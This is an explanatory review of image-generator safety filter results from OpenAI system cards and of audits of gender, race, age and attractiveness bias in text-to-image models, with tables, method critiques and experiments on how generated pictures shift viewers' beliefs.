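On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. Both effects were much smaller on prompts modelled on real use. These prompts covered the categories that OpenAI's safety policies deal with, so the 7% is not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

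OpenAI tested the safeguards in Images 2.0, released in April 2026, by generating 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The check on finished pictures caught 598 of these, and the check on prompts caught another 60. Neither check caught the remaining 27, which made up 0.9% of all the images.

A second check helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The prompt check caught 77% of all the forbidden pictures and 69% of those the picture check missed, so their mistakes overlapped only slightly.

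OpenAI trained the "thinking" version of Images 2.0, which plans a picture before drawing it, to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. Before filtering, only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. The filters caught a smaller share of those images, 87.5% compared with 96.1%, so the final rate was almost the same, with 0.8% of all the thinking version's images slipping through. Perhaps the requests that got past the thinking version's training were also harder for the filters to recognise.

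OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks the results down by subject. The table shows some of the figures for Sunburst, one of the release's two models. The prompts were again designed to produce forbidden images.

| Subject of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
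| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Requests on most subjects usually produced a harmless picture, but sexual requests were usually blocked. Users' protection from sexual images therefore depends mainly on the filters, which a person running open weights can leave out.

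Images 2.0 had shown an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the drop to 1.09% was not statistically significant. For sexual prompts, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which is consistent with a drop from four unsafe pictures to one in a test of 193 prompts.

Even a low failure rate can matter at OpenAI's scale of 4 billion images a week. If one request in a thousand were as hostile as the test prompts, and 1.09% of those succeeded, users would obtain about 44,000 prohibited images a week. The one-in-a-thousand rate is hypothetical, and OpenAI warns that its test results do not show how often such prompts occur in normal use.

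OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often the filters wrongly block requests. A system that blocked every request would score perfectly on the cards' tests, so readers can't tell whether the newer filters are more accurate than those of 2025 or only stricter.

### Real people and children

OpenAI tried to stop the DALL-E models from producing any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who can opt out, while still forbidding sexual and certain other kinds of images of them. It also sought to block realistic images of public figures who are minors. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the company's head of model behaviour (writing as reservoirsamples), describes the change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Narrower rules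 permit satire and history lessons, but filtering then depends on what a picture means as well as whom it shows.

The rules for children were stricter. At launch, users could ask for a realistic picture of an invented child but couldn't edit a photograph of a real one. A classifier sorted each upload as showing a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. It was meant to choose "child" if a child and an adult appeared together.

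In OpenAI's test on close to 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, missing about 33. Only 80% of the pictures it labelled "child" showed one, which implies about 270 mistakes among roughly 1,350 pictures given that label. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children and acknowledged that it could misjudge younger-looking adults.

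OpenAI also compared uploads with hashes of known CSAM, and used a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for new material in uploads and generated pictures. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced the company's own classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. A flagged upload would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, and human reviewers would see fewer false alarms.

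Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images, and that their makers have been reluctant to publish evidence of how well the classifiers work.

### Whom the filters misjudge

A filter with a low average error rate can still make most of its mistakes on one group. DALL-E 2's training filters are the best-documented case among image generators, though the caption counts can't distinguish bias in the classifiers from sexualised web data. Most of the images the filters removed broke no rule, so many of the removed pictures of women were probably harmless.

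Journalists have found the same pattern in other companies' filters. In 2023 Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested image-moderation services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft for the *Guardian*. The services often rated photographs of women, including pictures of exercise and pregnancy, as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. These services were sold for moderating photographs, so the result doesn't show how strictly today's image generators treat women's bodies.

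To test whether a generator's filters block some groups more than others, a researcher could request harmless pictures that differ only in the person shown, such as a man and a woman at a swimming pool, and compare how often the system blocks each one. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no such comparison. The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, which OpenAI (2026) published with its new classifier, does have a section on performance by demographic group.

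## Audits of who appears in generated images

Researchers generate many images and count the people in them to find out whom a generator tends to depict when the user doesn't specify.

### How an audit works

An auditor writes prompts that specify neither gender nor race, such as "a photo of an engineer", and generates many images from each. Human raters or a classifier then record the perceived gender and race of the people shown. The auditor compares each group's share with a standard, such as an even split or official workforce statistics.

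An audit can detect smaller imbalances when it uses more pictures. If a generator draws men and women equally often, a batch of 100 pictures will usually contain between 40 and 60 men, so a count of 57 is weak evidence that the generator draws men more often. In a batch of 2,000 pictures, the share of men will usually be between 48% and 52%.

Three audits from 2022 and 2023 established the approach that later ones followed. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of prompts and images in each. Federico Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 10 prompts, and Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, generated 30 for each of 146. The Bloomberg journalists Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass generated 300 for each of 14 prompts and had people rate the skin tones. All three audits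 compared their counts with American population data.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises the two academic audits. In Bianchi's audit, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced images for occupation prompts that reflected historical stereotypes and no longer matched the workforce. In Luccioni's audit, men and white people dominated the images from Stable Diffusion and the other generators tested.

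### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion to see whether newer versions are less biased. They chose 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. For each occupation they wrote five prompts, such as "a person working as a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and made 20 images per prompt with each version. A program called DeepFace labelled the gender of the person in each of the 8,000 images.

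Men made up 76.4% of the total. Even in the ten historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men.

The table compares the versions, oldest first. The shortfall is how many percentage points lower women's share was in the images than in the American workforce. Gupta and Brown published it for all 20 jobs and for the historically female ones, and the column for male jobs was calculated from those two figures.

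| Version | Men | Shortfall of women, all jobs | Historically female jobs | Historically male jobs | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 13.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 15.4 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 14.8 | 29.1 |

The share of men in Stable Diffusion's images rose up to SDXL and then fell. Version 3 Medium's improvement over version 1.5 came entirely from historically female jobs. In historically male jobs, women appeared slightly less often than in version 1.5. Version 3 Medium drew pilots as men 98% of the time, for example, compared with 80% to 88% for earlier versions.

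The stereotype score measures the average distance from an even split between men and women, on a scale of 0 to 50, and 3 Medium scores no better than version 1.5. The score ignores direction, so an occupation 60% male counts the same as one 40% male. In 3 Medium, the share of men among both teachers and social workers fell from over 70% to 45%, which would have lowered the score, but other jobs, such as pilot, moved further from an even split and cancelled the gain.

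The gaps for some jobs are large. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those drawn by version 2.1, and 48% of scientists but between 1% and 18% of those drawn by the four versions. A few of the workforce figures are rough. The 46% used for "cleaner", for example, averages janitors (29% women) with maids and housekeepers (89% women). The average shortfall across all 20 jobs is 20 to 31 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 20 to 46, but the upper figure applies only to the historically female jobs.

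SDXL may look worse here than in ordinary use, because Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels to fit a home graphics card, and SDXL is designed for 1024 by 1024.

DeepFace also labelled race. White people made up 56.7% of the images from version 1.5 and 62.0% of those from 3 Medium. Across all four versions, 9.7% of the images showed Black people and 0.7% showed Indian people.

In a test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with 20 images for each of five jobs, about 70% of the people shown were men, compared with about 85% for the Stable Diffusion versions on the same jobs. With so few images, the figure for any one job could be off by 20 points.

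Faster versions of an image generator can also be more biased than the original. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SDXL with three faster models distilled from it, which means they were trained to reproduce its results in fewer steps. All three scored worse than SDXL on matching real demographics and on following instructions about a person's sex, race or age.

### "A person" and "someone"

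*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, by Roberto Balestri, examines whom commercial generators depict when the prompt names no occupation, since occupations carry their own stereotypes. Balestri ran each of four prompts 400 times on each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in January 2026. The table gives the share of the 3,200 images that DeepFace labelled as men.

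| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 70.6% of the people in images from OpenAI's model were men, while 93.7% of those in images from Google's model were women. Pooling the results would have shown a fairly mild imbalance of 61.5% women and hidden the larger, opposite imbalances in the two models.

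DeepFace labelled 96.9% of the people from OpenAI's model and 95.9% of those from Google's as white. It labelled none of the 1,600 people from Google's model as Black or Asian. Most people from both models also looked young, with an average estimated age of 31.7 for OpenAI's and 26.5 for Google's.

Balestri suggests that Google may have tried to correct an older bias towards men and gone too far, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its web data. This can't be tested from the counts, because neither company has published enough about its training.

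OpenAI's model generated images of almost all men when the prompt said "a human being", but mostly women when it said "someone", though most people would treat the two as interchangeable. With 400 images per prompt, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Gupta and Brown also report that prompt wording affects the male share, and that the effect is larger in newer versions. The standard deviation of the male share across their five prompts rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. But each prompt had only 20 images per occupation. For an evenly split occupation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, so much of the measured effect could be noise. Chance could also explain the rise, since 3 Medium produced a near-even split for more occupations, and chance variation is largest there.

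Audits of the same model can also produce different results. *BAFIS* (2026) tested several generators on occupations and found that DALL-E 3 produced a nearly even gender split, whereas OpenAI's own test of the model found 86% men. The two tests used different prompts and may also have accessed the model differently. *BAFIS* also ran its prompts in German, which reduced the gender imbalance for most groups of occupations. All the generators it tested favoured white faces in both languages.

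### Men at work and women posing

*Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined what the people in generated images are doing. Counting women and men would show no problem with a prompt such as "a woman firefighter", because the user will nearly always get one.

Researchers tested four open image generators on 20 occupations. For each occupation, they made pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, changing only "man" to "woman" in the prompt. An AI model described every picture without mentioning gender, and the researchers compiled a fixed list of visual details from the descriptions. The model then answered yes or no to whether each detail appeared in each picture.

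All four generators more often showed the men doing the job and the women idle, posing or smiling at the camera. Men also held more of the tools, such as the firefighter's hose. One generator, PixArt-Σ, showed the man working more than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations. When the prompt mentioned no occupation, both sexes simply posed, so the difference in posture depends on the job as well as on gender. The difference was generally largest in jobs that few women hold.

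Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years for one generator to 9.1 for another, and in three of the four generators the gap was larger for higher-paid jobs.

The direction of these gaps is well supported, but their size depends on which AI model describes the pictures. In the same sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, women were performing a task less often than men by 6 percentage points according to Google's Gemini and by 19 points according to Anthropic's Claude.

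Specifying one trait in a prompt can also change another in the images. Luo and colleagues used SDXL Turbo, one of the faster models, to generate images of tennis players. Women made up 51% of the results when the prompt did not mention race, 56% for "White", 40% for "Black", 35% for "East Asian" and 22% for "South Asian". A user who adds a race to make a set of pictures more varied may therefore get fewer women.

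### Who looks attractive

Groups that appear equally often in generated images can still be treated unequally in another way. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with eight occupations and either "male" or "female", and never mentioned looks. Three programs scored the generated faces by predicting how people would rate their attractiveness.

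One program ranked White faces highest and another ranked Korean faces highest, but all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, with Nigerian faces last.

To check whether the scoring programs are biased toward White faces, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. On the main measure, White faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces among the photographs and 0.61 above them among the generated pictures. The programs may well be biased, but that can't account for the whole gap among the generated pictures.

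When Luo and colleagues prompted five generators with "an attractive person", nearly everyone in the images was under about 30, and most were women. White people made up 79% of the results from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 92% and 100% of those from the other four.

### Comics and storyboards

Most audits use photographs of one person. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) examined images that tell a story. Its 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each described two people without saying which of them had some trait or failing. One prompt described a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom turns out to be unhelpful. The researchers requested each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, went against it or did neither.

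For four commercial models from OpenAI and Google, 25.9% of the photographs followed the stereotype. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

The published shares also imply that about 37% of comics went against the stereotype, compared with about 12% of photographs. A photograph can show two people standing side by side, but a comic's story has to make one of them fail, so more of the comics either followed or contradicted the stereotype. Among the pictures that did either, roughly 69% of photographs and 54% of comics followed it. Stereotypical pictures still made up a larger share of all comics than of all photographs.

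The stories included details that counting roles would not capture. They showed the unhelpful truck driver as confused and incompetent, but the unhelpful optometrist as too busy. The models drew a blind person as needing help with everyday tasks, and used purple hair in a photograph and drinks in a storyboard to indicate mental illness. These are individual examples, with no rates for each kind of disability.

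Korean prompts led to stereotyped pictures 7.2 points more often than English ones. The Korean prompts also produced Western people and backgrounds in scenes that should have had Korean ones, and speech bubbles that mixed Korean with English or Japanese.

Images from two open models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, favored neither side in 93.6% of cases. Park and colleagues attribute this to the models being unable to follow such complicated prompts, so a low bias score may only mean that a generator failed at the task. Only one researcher judged each image, though the judges had agreed almost perfectly in a trial on 390 of the images.

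### Checking the classifiers

The audits by Gupta and Brown and by Balestri both rely on DeepFace, a program trained mainly on photographs of real people. To test whether it works on generated images, *Newer Is Not Fairer* had one of its two authors check 50 of them, and that author agreed with the program's gender label on 48 (96%). With so few images, the true rate of agreement could be from about 86% to 99%. The paper reports no such check for race.

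*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a larger test, which ran three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. The faces came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", which specified what each face should show.

| Classifier | Correct on race | Correct on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
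| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

DeepFace's 7.3% error rate on gender could affect one of Gupta and Brown's main results. In the worst case, every error would label a woman as a man, and the true share of men would be 7.3 points lower than reported. The overall figure would drop from 76.4% to about 69%, which is still far from even. But the figure for historically female jobs would drop from 57.6% to about 50%, eliminating the male majority. Women would still be badly under-represented, since they hold about 81% of those jobs on average. In practice some errors probably cancel out, and the error rate may differ on images from older versions of Stable Diffusion.

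These accuracy figures may be too high. A prompt for "a Black woman" may produce a typical example, while neutral prompts also produce faces that are hard to classify. Luo and colleagues had ten people label 1,000 generated images and found that CLIP was right on race only 71.4% of the time, with almost the same four racial categories as the first test. The first test used cropped faces, which may have made the task easier, and CLIP's results also depend on the wording of the labels. CLIP was right on age 37.9% of the time with three age bands to choose from, hardly better than guessing.

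Auditors can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the classifier on the pictures they mean to count. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) checked the FairFace classifier on images from its eight generators, with 100 images for each combination of gender, race and age group. Luo and colleagues went further and trained a newer model on 195,028 FairFace photographs, raising its accuracy on their generated images to 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age.

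Better training doesn't help with people the categories leave out, such as non-binary people. In a 2023 study that Balestri cites, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan compared pictures with one another instead. Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were most similar to its pictures of light-skinned Western men and least similar to those of non-binary and non-Western people.

Automated scores can also become less reliable as generators change. The programs that Alvero and colleagues used rated faces from successive versions of Midjourney, a commercial generator, as progressively less attractive and closer to ordinary photographs. But human raters, using a seven-point scale, scored version 6 about 1.0 point above photographs and version 8 about 1.6 points above. The programs were trained on real photographs and may not detect what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces.

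### Measuring skin tone

Skin colour seems easier to measure than race, since a program can read it from the pixels. Auditors then match it to a scale. The six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, distinguishes poorly between darker tones. The ten-tone Monk scale covers them better.

A warm lamp or a sunset darkens and reddens skin in a picture, which according to Balestri can move a face by more than one step on the Monk scale. He therefore adjusted each image before measuring skin tone. His program evened out the contrast, treated the brightest parts of the background as white and shifted all the colours to match. It then excluded the eyes, lips and eyebrows and averaged the most common colours in the remaining skin.

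After this correction, the average skin tone on the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, ranged across prompts from 3.4 to 3.9 for OpenAI's model and from 4.2 to 5.1 for Google's. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the faces from Google's model were Fitzpatrick types III or IV, the middle of that scale.

That is hard to reconcile with DeepFace's classification of 95.9% of the people in the same model's images as white. Many people seen as white have type III skin, so both results could be right. Alternatively, DeepFace may have labeled some light brown faces white, or the correction may have left some faces too dark. Balestri judged the corrected images by eye and didn't test the method on faces of known skin tone, so the study can't show which explanation is correct.

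He also reports that women had darker skin than men in the pictures, and suggests that blush and warm make-up distorted the measurement. The difference between the two generators could be enough to explain the gap in skin tone, because Google's model drew mostly women and darker skin. With OpenAI's model, the word "someone" produced the most women and, by a small margin, the lightest skin.

### Places and surnames

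A prompt such as "a person" has no obvious correct answer, and workforce statistics cover only occupations, so Mucher and colleagues proposed prompts that include other facts correlated with race. American courts already accept such proxies as evidence of discrimination, for example when a bank refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods. The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, made 100 images for each with three generators, and compared the results with census figures for that occupation, place or surname.

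They summarised each comparison by the total variation distance, where P(x) is the share of group x in the pictures and Q(x) its share in the census:

TVD = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose that, in the census, 60% of people with some surname are Black and 40% are White, while 20% of the people in the pictures are Black and 80% are White. The distance is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the pictures would have to change to match the census. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

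| Generator | Average distance from census | Average lightness of faces classified as Black (0 = black, 100 = white) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 |

All three generators drew too few Black people. The shortfall was largest for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, which drew only 172 in 15,000 images. Its share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore".

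Stable Diffusion's images matched the census least closely, partly because they overrepresented Asian people in roles such as chief executive and actor. They also had the darkest and most varied skin tones. A school would therefore choose Flux Schnell or Imagen to match the census, but Stable Diffusion to get a wide range of skin tones.

The method still requires a person or a model to assign a race to each face. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared its labels with those of two team members on 300 images. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463 on a similar scale.

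Gemini labelled faces Hispanic more often than either human labeller did, often when they labelled the same face white. The classifier may therefore explain the finding that Imagen drew too many Hispanic people for place names. A better classifier might not help much, because Hispanic people can have any skin colour or facial features, and the census figures record how people identify themselves.

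## Amplification of inequality and effects on viewers

If a generator draws too few women, it may be copying an inequality in its training pictures or exaggerating it. Researchers say a generator amplifies inequality when its output is more unequal than some baseline, but they don't all use the same baseline.

### Three baselines

In a hypothetical occupation, women are 40% of the workers, 30% of the people in the training pictures and 20% of the people a generator draws. The generator's share of women is 20 percentage points below their share in the workforce, 10 points below their share in the training pictures and 30 points below an equal split.

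The model introduced only the 10-point gap, which is half of the shortfall relative to the workforce. The other half arose earlier, when people chose whom to photograph and what to publish. Comparing the pictures with an equal split measures how unequal they are but can't show where the inequality came from.

The baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If 35% of the people the generator drew were women, its pictures would be less unequal than its training pictures but more unequal than the workforce. A developer looking for a fault in the model needs the comparison with the training data, while checking whether the pictures misrepresent a job requires the comparison with the workforce.

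Pictures on the web already overrepresent men somewhat. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared the top 100 Google Images results for each of 685 occupations with American employment figures. Averaged across occupations, men were about 54% of the workers but 57.5% of the faces in the images.

### Captions and prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared gender bias in generated pictures with gender bias in the training data. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 four prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 pictures per prompt. For comparison, they took 500 random LAION pictures for each occupation, all with captions that named the occupation. They kept only pictures with a single face, used CLIP to classify the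 person's gender, and dropped any picture for which CLIP's probability was below 90%.

If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For the invented occupation, A is 30 − 20, or 10 points. A negative result would mean the generated pictures were closer to an even split than the training pictures. The researchers' averages exclude occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other.

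By this method, version 1.4 amplified the imbalance by 12.57 points on average. But nearly 60% of the captions specified a gender, while the prompts never did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images overall, but 40% where the caption mentioned gender and 10% where it didn't. Women also made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated, which matches the training images whose captions most resemble the prompt.

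The same word can also refer to different people in captions and prompts. A caption containing "president" may describe the head of a company or an association, but the bare prompt mostly produced images of heads of state.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. They tried removing captions with gender words, selecting the captions closest in wording to each prompt, and doing both. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

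| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 and 70% in version 1.5.

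The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts for version 1.4, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because some captions specify gender, such as "female mechanic", and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of how much the model amplifies bias.

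After both corrections, the remaining amplification depended on the prompt's wording. Version 1.4 still amplified by 8.72 points when the occupation followed "A portrait photo of", but by only 1.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when it followed "A photo of the face of".

Seshadri and colleagues make a good case that these versions of Stable Diffusion mostly copied the gender balance of their data, but that doesn't improve the results for users. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women, although women were 25% of the engineers in the model's training pictures. The researchers suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what people type.

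Other work has repeated the uncorrected numbers. The survey by Smith and colleagues gives the drop from 25% to 10% as its example of amplification but doesn't mention that the images with matching captions also showed 10% women.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) compared 10,000 SDXL pictures of "a person" with 88,714 pictures from LAION-5B, which they treated as SDXL's training data. Men made up 65% of the generated people and about half of those in LAION-5B, while white people made up 47% and 63% respectively. On these figures, SDXL increased the imbalance between men and women but reduced the dominance of white people. However, as in the earlier comparison, the researchers did not match the captions to the prompt, so the model may not have caused either change.

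### Models without captions

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train a model without captions. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The photographs came with labels for 40 traits, but the researchers trained the models on the images alone. They then generated 10,000 faces and ran the same classifier on real and generated faces, so that its errors would partly cancel out.

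The share of faces with a given trait changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for traits with a fairly clear boundary, such as wearing glasses or being male, and by 3.25 points for traits that are a matter of degree, such as smiling or looking young. Many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the pictures can change how many of them are labeled.

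These averages measure the size of changes in inequality, whether increases or reductions. They still suggest that a diffusion model can reproduce the make-up of its training pictures fairly closely when it generates images without a prompt.

### Settings that change the result

Most generators don't simply reproduce what they learned, because they use a technique called guidance to make pictures fit the prompt better. At each step, the program predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

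guided prediction = prediction without prompt + (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At a guidance weight of w = 0, the program uses only the prediction made with the prompt. At w = 2, it triples the difference that the prompt makes. If the word "lawyer" makes a suit and a male face more likely, guidance strengthens both effects.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested how guidance strength and the number of generation steps affect bias. They trained a model on faces chosen so that nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated faces followed this pattern less often than the training faces when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong, so the same model could reduce or amplify the bias in its data depending on the settings.

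The number of steps also affected the gender balance of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. When Roos and colleagues increased it, the share of men in images generated from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. This shows that the setting changes the bias. It does not show that the model amplifies the bias in its training data, because they did not estimate how many of the lawyers in LAION are women.

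An audit therefore describes a model at the settings tested. Gupta and Brown ran all four Stable Diffusion versions with 30 steps and the same guidance strength, and the versions might rank differently at other settings.

A related experiment shows how much a system can exaggerate a bias when it has to give a single answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a classifier to say whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. In one version, the training labels were random except that 53% were "sad", and the classifier labelled every group in the test "sad". Always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when the pictures offer no information about the label. An image generator can avoid this because it draws at random from many possible pictures, but strong guidance pushes it towards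 typical ones.

### Who counts as a cleaner

Official job categories don't always match the words in a prompt, which complicates using the workforce as a baseline, even if it seems the easiest one to look up. Across the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, women made up between 8% and 20% of the people drawn as cleaners. The gap between those figures and the actual share of women depends on which American workers count as cleaners.

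| Reference category | Women in the category | Shortfall of women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | 9 to 21 points |
| Average of the two categories | 46% | 26 to 38 points |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | 69 to 81 points |

The paper puts the middle range at 26 to 42 points, but its own percentages give 38 as the upper limit.

These generators drew too few women by all three references, but the result for a better generator would depend on the reference used. A generator that drew 46% women would match the average, but it would show 17 percentage points too many women for janitors and 43 too few for maids. An auditor could avoid much of the problem by asking for "a hotel housekeeper" and "an office janitor" separately.

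The word "scientist" is nearly as ambiguous, since women are about 20% of American physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. In all four versions, the share of women was below even the 20% for physicists.

### Image searches and beliefs

A distorted set of pictures does more harm if it changes what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether it does, using photographs from Google in March 2022. They registered their plan in advance and recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished.

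Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero, in either direction. Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 (3% of the slider's length) further from zero than those in the text group or the control group, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which averaged −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

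Participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they linked men with science and women with the arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group on the test's standard scale. It also scored 0.05 higher than the text group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because the test scores were less stable across their studies than the slider ratings were.

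Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the difference in ratings is good evidence that searching for images strengthened gender associations. Smith and colleagues cite the study as evidence that pictures alter beliefs about the actual shares of women and men in a job, but participants used the slider to rate which gender they associated with a job, not to estimate what proportion of its workers were women. Someone who links nursing more strongly with women after a search may still estimate the proportion of nurses who are women as accurately as before.

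### Generated pictures and beliefs

Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 portraits of financial managers, and 85 of the portraits showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44% of these jobs.

The experiment split 100 participants into two groups of 50. In each of 100 rounds, participants first saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 rounds. The other group looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the first task.

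| Group | White men chosen before | White men chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 13), a standardised effect size of 0.46, which is usually considered small to medium. The effect appeared again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

Two and a half minutes of viewing was enough to produce this shift. But participants answered the same question again right after seeing hundreds of portraits labelled as financial managers, nearly all of white men, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about or taken the portraits as a hint about the expected answer. Neither group saw a balanced set of managers, so the experiment can't show whether more varied pictures would have had the opposite effect.

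In a preregistered randomised experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, people who saw an inclusive set of generated faces showed less racial and gender bias afterwards, while people who saw a non-inclusive set showed more. This is the most direct evidence that changing a generator's output could benefit viewers as well as the people it depicts.

Telling participants that the faces were AI-generated made no detectable difference. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the effect comes entirely from what the pictures show, but failing to detect a difference is not enough to establish that. If they are right, a visible "made with AI" label would do little to protect viewers from stereotypes.

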